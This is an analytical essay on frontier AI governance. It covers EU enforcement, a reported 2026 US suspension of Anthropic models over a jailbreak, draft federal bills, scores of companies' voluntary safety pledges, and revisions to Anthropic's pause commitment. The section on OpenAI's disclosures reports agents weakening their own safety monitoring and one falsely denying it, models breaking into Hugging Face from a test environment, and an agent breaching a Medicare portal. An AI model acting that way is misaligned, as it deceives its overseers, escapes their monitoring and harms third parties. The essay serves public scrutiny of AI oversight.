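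None of these laws lets a state block a release in advance. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models, according to a legislative committee's *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025).

### How European scientists can trigger an investigation

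The EU's AI Act connects scientific advice to legal power more directly than any American law. The European Commission supervises developers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties took effect. The Act also created a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of every AI developer. In 2025, the Commission set out to recruit 60 members for two-year terms.

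Unlike the UN's panel, the European one can start a process that may end with a model leaving the market:

1. The panel sends the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or that it meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules on systemic risk. The panel has to give its reasons.
2. The Commission informs a board of national representatives and can demand documents from the developer.
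3. If the documents don't settle the matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do this, including members of the panel, and can require access to the model and even its source code.
4. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can tell the developer to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

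A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

The scientific panel can alert the AI Office, but officials decide whether to investigate. The panel will also struggle to justify an alert if a company holds the evidence. The Act partly addresses this by letting the panel ask the Commission to demand information on its behalf.

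A developer that has signed the EU's code of practice can use the code's measures to show that it complies with the AI Act, and the Commission mainly checks whether it has carried them out. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. It avoids the code's paperwork but must still meet all its obligations under the Act. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

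### Blocking a release: the June 2026 suspension

The United States has no law for licensing AI models, yet its government took two of them out of use in June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and a closely related model, Mythos 5. It acted under export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. American rules can also treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the directive covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic employees (Fortune, 2026).

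Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying. ABC News also reported the shutdown in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI.

According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable. It had seen a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. The administration took the danger more seriously. Bove writes that it feared hostile actors could get past the models' safeguards.

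The government relaxed the restrictions in stages. In late June, it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model. This ended a standoff of 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access the next day.

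It is hard to tell what made the models acceptable. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had added safeguards. Lutnick said the government had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its future frontier models before release. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is, so the companies began to agree on how to measure the problem only after the government had acted on it.

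The directive took two leading models offline within hours, which showed that the government had the power to act. But the government published no test results, no threshold that the models had failed and no finding that they later passed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials overreacted to a trivial flaw or let a dangerous model return too soon.

The lack of reasons also made it harder to rule out political motives. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Citing Politico, Bove adds that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. This does not prove that the directive was a punishment. Officials may have had secret evidence, and the most detailed account of the flaw comes from Anthropic, which wanted to offer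 Fable again. But the main export-control statute, passed in 2018, exempts most decisions of this kind from the usual rules on public comment and court review, so Anthropic had few ways to test the government's case.

Italy handled a similar step more openly in 2023, when its data protection authority temporarily stopped ChatGPT from processing Italian users' data. The authority published its legal objections, then a list of conditions, and OpenAI restored the service about four weeks after the order. That dispute was about privacy, and the authority had an existing law to apply. Frontier risks are harder to define, which is a good reason to settle the tests before an emergency.

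Anthropic itself accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes its call for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, concludes in *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* that without a clear statute, both governments and developers may be unsure how to manage advanced systems.

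### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three proposals that would supply such a statute, none of which is law. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) find that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None of the proposals would override stronger state laws.

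| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who decides | The government, with no binding federal safety standards | The government, which must approve a model before release | The Commerce Secretary, with government safety standards |
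| What the government can stop | Dangerous models | Any advanced model without approval | Dangerous models, and growth in capabilities beyond set limits |
| Stage | Revised bill | Announced 3 December | Discussion draft |

Under the MONITOR Act's licensing system, a model could not be released until the regulator approved it, so the developer would bear the burden of any delay. The FRONTIER Act would let a release go ahead unless the government intervened, leaving the public to bear the risk if officials were slow or unsure. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice.

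The SAFE AI Act extends further into companies' internal operations. Its evaluators would test models before developers used them internally as well as before release. CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow and require developers to maintain a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

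A bill of this kind would be hard to pass. SAFE is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress not to create any new federal body to make rules for AI, and argued that states should not regulate AI development. If Congress followed both recommendations, frontier developers in the United States would be subject mainly to existing agencies and to laws written for other purposes, such as export controls.

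### Would agencies be too slow, or too short of experts?

Opponents doubt that any agency could keep up with AI. John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules, and that mandatory transparency is therefore the right starting point. The SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay supports his argument. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every four to seven months, as in the measurements the UN panel cited, it would increase roughly 6- to 23-fold before most of the Act applied.

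Agencies are slow mainly at writing rules. Lutnick's department halted Fable and Mythos in an evening. Supporters of regulation therefore want a statute to grant emergency powers immediately and leave technical details to officials who can revise them. California was more cautious about letting officials revise details. From 2027, its Department of Technology must review every year whether the law's definitions still fit the technology, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

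David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, made a broader objection before the president signed the June order. CGTN, citing Politico and other media, reports that he warned Trump the order would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. The order asked only for voluntary access. Companies can plan a launch around a 30-day review but not around an unexplained letter on a Friday evening, so clear rules could be better for business than the present uncertainty.

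The shortage of expertise is harder to solve. A regulator would have to compete with the companies for the few hundred outside specialists who already work on frontier AI. Thirteen people wrote the Carnegie report on SB 53. One has since moved to Anthropic and another to the California emergency office that receives incident reports. A member of the report's advisory group now works at OpenAI. Such moves can bring knowledge into government or take it out, and they make regulatory capture more likely.

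The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would reduce the number of experts the government needs by relying on private verifiers. Officials would still need enough skill to recognise a poor evaluation. Charging developers could help pay for officials with that skill, and Cooley notes that New York and Illinois will make large developers help pay to administer their laws.

### Political misuse and the advantage to large firms

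A government with the power to stop dangerous models could also use it to punish a company that has annoyed it, or to spare one that has pleased it. The current proposals do not remove this danger, because they place the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss. The SAFE AI Act would let the secretary decide which releases to block. The same office lifted the June suspension after negotiating with Anthropic. The White House's reported request for informal reports from CAISI officials adds to the concern.

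Supporters reply that refusing to pass a law would leave the danger in place, since the government suspended two models without one. A statute could make misuse harder by requiring an expert finding, published reasons and a quick appeal. The US Food and Drug Administration can already halt a drug trial by telephone, but it must explain the order to the sponsor in writing within 30 days. The June suspension lasted only 18 days, so AI would need a shorter deadline. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise "due process", and whether the final text provides it may matter as much as the power itself.

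Critics also suspect that large developers welcome regulation because it burdens their smaller rivals more. In 2023, OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A company with a large legal department can handle a licence application that would exhaust a start-up's resources.

Legislators have responded by exempting small companies. SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to firms with more than $500 million in revenue. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the July version of the FRONTIER Act applied its audit requirement to developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A supporter quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, says this would let smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red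 tape.

These exemptions protect competition but weaken safety somewhat, because a small company could still build a dangerous model. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need another law.

Exemptions also don't reduce large firms' influence over the rules that apply to them. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic can want a fair process for blocking models and still prefer one that would rarely block its own. Independent experts can help legislators notice the difference, provided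 the experts see the text before it becomes law.

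## Whether AI companies keep their voluntary commitments

Most proposals to give public bodies power over frontier AI are still drafts, and the laws that exist are new. The best evidence of how developers behave without legal pressure therefore comes from the promises they have made since 2023. Three groups of researchers have graded those promises, or the practices behind them, mainly from what the companies chose to publish.

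### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments: the seven original signatories, eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who find flaws in its models. A company earned a point if, by the end of 2024, it had published enough evidence that it was doing what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

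The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of them scored zero. The paper's text lists Palantir, a data analysis company, among the 11, but its table of scores gives Palantir full marks, which would raise the average to 23 percent.

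A company could keep a promise and still score zero, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public proof. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company that guards its model weights well has a good reason not to describe how. A zero is stronger evidence of a broken promise when the promise was to help outsiders report flaws, on which eight companies scored zero. A company that offered a reward for such reports would have little reason to hide it, since people have to know about the reward for it to attract any.

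Some of the high scores overstate how well the companies did. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92 percent, but half of the companies made no models that generate either and got most of their points automatically. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step because the commitments did not define how much protection was enough.

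These scores are dated, because they describe the companies' leading models of December 2024, and laws in Europe and California have since made some of the same disclosures compulsory. The study's advice is less dated. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report publicly on what they have done to keep a promise, for example six months after making it. The White House accord of September 2026 does not require such reports.

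### How much do safety frameworks promise?

A company can easily keep a promise that commits it to very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined how much 12 companies committed to in the safety frameworks they published after the Seoul summit. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, and released it in December, later revising it.

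The researchers used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who is responsible for doing so. One criterion, for instance, is whether the framework states the most harm the company will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. The researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on every criterion. They gave less credit when a company wrote "we may consider" a measure than when it wrote "we will" take it.

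Anthropic scored highest overall with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. The median was 18 percent, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since they were comparing it with industries that have had decades of practice. But immature science explains only part of the shortfall, because a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median.

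Independent oversight was especially weak. Eight of the 12 companies scored zero for having a senior executive in charge of risk, and only Anthropic described such a job in detail. Seven scored zero on internal audit. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and Anthropic and OpenAI later disagreed over this issue with the evaluators they had offered to embed. Only G42, an Emirati company, had a well-defined management committee for AI risk. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. Most companies did better at explaining how they decide whether to release a model, and ten scored at least 50 percent.

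A framework's score measures what a company wrote, and the company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests. Stelling and colleagues give xAI as an example of a company that behaved worse. It launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (a report on a model's abilities and tests), although it had promised in its framework to share test results. Its draft framework had also set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded them in tests of hacking ability, and xAI left them out of the final framework, published that August.

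Public information is enough to confirm the clearest broken promise. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that had not done so at the time of their assessment: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline.

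### The AI Safety Index

The finding about Mistral and Z.ai comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Besides promises, the index covers areas such as models' performance in safety tests, protection for whistleblowers and harm that products have already caused.

The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades. Anthropic received the top grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each a D-. Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek failed.

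The publisher isn't neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Its indicators include whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and whether the company answered the institute's own survey. The reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether one severe reviewer lowered a company's overall grade. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users can add the safeguards they need. Readers who distrust the grades can still use the evidence the institute published with them.

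Four companies appear in all three assessments, and their results show how much depends on the yardstick.

| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the score measures | Public evidence of keeping the 2023 promises | How much the safety framework commits to | Experts' judgement of safety practices |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
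| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |

Both results are accurate, so a company can advertise the first while a critic cites the second. The three assessments agree more on how the companies rank than on how high they score. Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in all three. However, each assessment gives companies credit for publishing a lot, so a careful company that published little would score badly.

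The reviewers also found a gap in testing. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing had finished only after "some period of broad internal use". A company can do this and still keep a promise to test models before release. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, so a model can do damage before it is released.

The index also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic's case has the fullest public record.

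### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out "AI Safety Levels", with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. The company said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time. In May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of causing catastrophe unless adequate protections were in place.

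According to GovAI, the 2023 policy already allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the October 2024 version widened this exception to the promise, saying that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection.

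Version 3.0 removed the pledge in February 2026. Anthropic gave several reasons:

- **Competition:** if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research.
- **Unclear thresholds:** its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that stronger models were available before they ended.
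- **Cost:** the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had said that security able to stop the most capable states' hackers was "currently not possible".
- **Politics:** governments had acted slowly, and the United States had come to put competitiveness and growth first.

Another justification GovAI mentions is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

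Anthropic has replaced the general pledge with a promise to delay in two situations. The first applies if it has a model able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second applies if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched their protection. Anthropic itself judges whether the evidence is strong enough in both cases, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell.

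The new policy compensates with more disclosure. Anthropic must publish regular risk reports and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of non-binding goals on which it publicly grades itself. The policy also added external review of the risk reports. Reviewers see a nearly complete report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may criticise the company's conduct as long as they don't reveal confidential information. In February 2026, none of Anthropic's models was advanced enough to require such a review, though the company was running pilots.

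Seen in sequence, the versions do not all move in one direction.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pledge to pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Time limit between full assessments rises from three months to six; wider exception for rivals' conduct |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | More detailed thresholds; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
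| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Removes the pause pledge; adds risk reports, the roadmap and external review |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | States that Anthropic may still pause in other situations |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the company's trust request an external review and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons |
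| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Redefines the threshold for automated AI research; requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction |

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy relaxed a security standard in the same month that the company first activated it. Anthropic explained that the main danger was large numbers of people getting past a model's filters, and that a few employees able to steal the model would hardly affect that danger. The argument is reasonable, but outsiders could not check whether it or the approaching deadline led to the change. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the current policy in early December 2026.

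### Did Anthropic break its word?

Critics argue that people relied on Anthropic's pledge. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, collects examples. When someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. If so, Anthropic gained trust and perhaps recruits from a promise that was weaker than its staff made it sound. One commenter on a LessWrong post about the change wrote that if the policy had always depended on what rivals did, Anthropic could have said so directly.

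Habryka's account rests on private conversations, but Hubinger's public, written reply shows that at least one well-informed employee read the policy as a commitment to pause.

The main defender was Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says he helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, partly to make companies work urgently on safeguards. The policy had some success in this respect. Anthropic says its old rules pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be and was looking for commitments that would achieve more.

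GovAI's commentators disliked the change at first, then came to see it more favourably. In their view, Anthropic could keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third option as the most honest, but warned that other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their own rules without adding any transparency. They also thought that if Anthropic believes only collective action will work, it should push harder for regulation than it has.

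The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wants the company held accountable for making the promise. Mowshowitz likewise thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before a model forced a decision. Anthropic withdrew its promise openly, before the promise had required it to pause, rather than secretly violating a rule in force. That difference may not matter much to anyone deciding whether to rely on the next promise.

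There is some evidence about how Anthropic has treated its new commitments. In February 2026, it set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal system that would find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) recorded the goal as complete in October, after the company compared the system's results with those of outside testers. Anthropic met the goal early, but it chose the goal itself and assessed its own result.

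On 30 November 2026, Anthropic slowed down, though no rule appears to have required it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company delayed training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how well a model follows people's intentions and values. The company may extend the delay in January. It was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. But *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delayed release, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a halt to the general release of new advanced models. The difference matters because a company that delays only the release can keep training a model and using it internally.

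Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and significantly harmed itself by doing so. A six-week delay is short, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement, so investors evidently did not expect the delay to hurt the company much. Still, it is evidence against the view that a developer will never slow down unless forced to.

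In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the delay, Amodei (2026) called for laws to slow the most dangerous kinds of progress. One of his proposals is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model may help to develop its successor. Nolan notes that Anthropic will try only a 14-day version on its own. The difference roughly measures how much further the company says it would go if its rivals had to do the same.

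### How other developers changed their pledges

OpenAI also added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, six months after Anthropic widened its own exception. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, and to announce any adjustment.

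One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also retreated. Stelling and colleagues had earlier found that Meta clearly committed to stop development if its safeguards failed, but only for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the commitment might not cover a model that only matched a dangerous rival.

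Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and Future of Life Institute reviewer, said that companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the companies' policies do. Anthropic's policy requires it to explain why it thinks a model's benefits justify the risks, and OpenAI says it would keep its safeguards stronger than those of the rival that prompted the change. But both policies now allow releases that earlier versions would probably have ruled out.

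The changes are also hard to reconcile with what the four companies promised in Seoul. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds, and the commitments contain no exception for a company whose rivals go ahead. Because each company chooses how to define its threshold, it can avoid an outright contradiction by defining it as the risk the company adds to what others already cause.

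The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models but reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Some people consider this a responsible change, but it shows again that a company may drop its published limits when its view of its own interests changes.

### What OpenAI disclosed in 2026, and when

All this evidence depends on companies reporting their own failures. OpenAI has reported unusually many. By 16 October 2026, it had described 19 cases in which its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) misbehaved, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Four days later, it described two more, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents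 might simply have been too persistent but said it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

These disclosures count in OpenAI's favour. They were embarrassing, and the one about Hugging Face prompted the search in which Anthropic found break-ins by its own models.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

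The delay of about three months was a failure of monitoring if OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, or of reporting if it knew and waited. Either way, the operator of a sensitive government system was unaware of a breach for months and had to rely on the company responsible to tell it.

The breach also shows the limits of scoring companies on their formal arrangements. Wang and colleagues had given OpenAI full marks for sharing information, partly because it had an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute. They checked whether the company had a channel to a government, but not whether it would use one promptly when something went wrong in another country. The 2023 commitments set no deadline for reporting incidents, so it is hard to say that OpenAI broke them. California's deadlines might not have helped either, because the state defines a critical incident narrowly.

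Readers also cannot use such a list to compare companies. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases dated from May or June, perhaps because its agents behaved worse in those months or because its staff searched those records most thoroughly. A rival that has published none may have safer agents, poorer monitoring or a legal department less willing to disclose incidents. As long as reporting is voluntary, a company that discloses more incidents risks looking more dangerous, which gives the others a reason to disclose less.

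### What would the companies have done anyway?

Even if companies kept every promise, that would not show that the promises changed what they did, because a company may promise only what it already does or plans to do. Wang and colleagues found that the first seven signatories scored 69 percent on average, while the eight that joined two months later scored 45 percent. They suspect that the first group's business practices already matched the commitments better. For example, all 16 companies reported what their models can do, which companies also do to sell their models.

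The study could not separate these effects because it did not score the companies before they signed or compare them with similar companies that never signed. Its automated searches also covered actions from the beginning of 2023, although the first companies signed in July, so some of the conduct it credited may predate the commitments.

The Seoul commitments allow a slightly better test because they had a deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before the summit, so it cannot have caused those. But Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and several others published their first frameworks in the weeks before the February 2025 deadline. Without the deadline, some of them would probably have published later or not at all. Mistral and Z.ai also signed but published no framework, and neither did DeepSeek or Alibaba, which never signed.

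One company's promises may also lead others to make similar ones. Amodei writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's. However, companies could copy weaker rules in the same way, and Amodei has an interest in believing that his company improves the others.

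European and Californian laws now require large developers to do some of what they once only promised, which makes it harder to tell whether they keep voluntary commitments. The Future of Life Institute noted that several companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, so their recent improvements may be a result of regulation, or of preparing for it.

The White House accord will raise the same difficulty in 2027. Its six signatories had already adopted several of the practices it describes, so a high score that year would partly reflect what they were doing before the accord. Researchers could avoid this by recording, before the deadlines at the end of December and January, which companies already have an outside auditor, an internal monitoring team and an independent board committee.

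## What self-regulation achieved in other industries

AI developers have made public safety promises only since 2023. American chemical companies and nuclear plant operators have regulated themselves for decades, and the results have differed greatly between the two industries.

### Why two companies might both break a promise

Suppose two companies promise to test their products more thoroughly. Keeping the promise costs a company 3 in staff time and delays. It also increases public trust in the industry, which is worth 2 to each company, even one that breaks its promise.

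If both companies comply, each gains 2 from its own effort and 2 from the other's, pays 3 and ends up with 1. If only one complies, it gains 2 and pays 3, so it loses 1, while its rival gains 2 for free. If neither complies, both get 0.

| One company's result | If the other complies | If the other breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|
| If it complies | 1 | −1 |
| If it breaks the promise | 2 | 0 |

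Complying costs a company 3 and brings it only 2 in return, so it is better off by 1 if it breaks the promise, whatever the other company does. Both companies therefore break it, even if their managers are honest, and each gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have had if both had complied.

Now suppose an inspector catches a company that breaks its promise with probability p, and the company then pays a penalty F. Breaking the promise still saves 1 but costs p × F on average, so the company is better off complying only if p × F is greater than 1. With a penalty of 4, the inspector has to catch more than a quarter of offenders. If the inspector catches only one in 20, the penalty has to exceed 20. If either p or F is zero, so is p × F, which means that neither inspections nor penalties, however large, have any effect on their own.

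Companies that deal with each other year after year may keep their promises without an inspector. In a simple example, two companies each stop complying for good once the other cheats, and a cheat gains one unit in the first year but loses one unit in every later year. A company then keeps its promise if it values next year's results more than half as much as this year's. This works only if the companies can see each other cheating.

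### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and most people did not distinguish between companies. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with a code called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

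The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. For example, it required companies to keep reducing waste, which a company could in theory do by using less office paper. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members graded their own progress each year, and the association expelled nobody.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether the code had reduced pollution. It followed 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Member companies, of which there were 130 in 1990 and 160 in 1996, owned about a third of the facilities. The other companies were the comparison group.

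The two researchers used the emissions of 246 toxic chemicals that facilities had to report to the government. Because some are far more dangerous than others, they gave more weight to chemicals that require an emergency response when smaller amounts are spilled. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then compared each facility's total with what they would expect given its number of employees and branch of the industry.

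Members polluted more than similar companies when the programme began and improved no faster afterwards. In some statistical models, they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with its own past, but this method depends on the few companies that joined or left during the study.

The whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half, so the code would have looked like a success without a comparison group. Wang and colleagues had no comparison group when they scored AI companies on their White House commitments.

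King and Lenox suggest that the code worked as a "smoke screen" because a company with a poor record could join, look like the careful members and escape some of the pressure to improve. The programme was set up to protect the industry's reputation, and a trade association can do that by changing public opinion as well as by reducing pollution.

The study covered only toxic emissions, and Responsible Care may have done better in other areas. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* cites interviews with 16 medium-sized members, all of which had begun auditing the safety of the firms that transported their chemicals. Nearly all had also involved their employees more in relations with local communities.

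### Did the wrong companies join?

Comparing companies that join a voluntary code with those that don't can mislead if the two groups differed from the start. Companies that find it hard to cut pollution may join to benefit from the code's reputation, which would make the code look less effective than it is. Companies that were about to cut pollution anyway may also join, which would make it look more effective.

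In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove this bias by using factors that made a company more likely to join but had no direct effect on the plant they were studying. For example, pressure from regulators over a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make joining more attractive to the whole company, but it would not directly clean up Dow's plant in Louisiana. Another factor was whether the company had belonged to the trade association before the code existed. Comparing plants that joined because of such factors with similar plants outside the programme gives a better estimate of the effect of membership.

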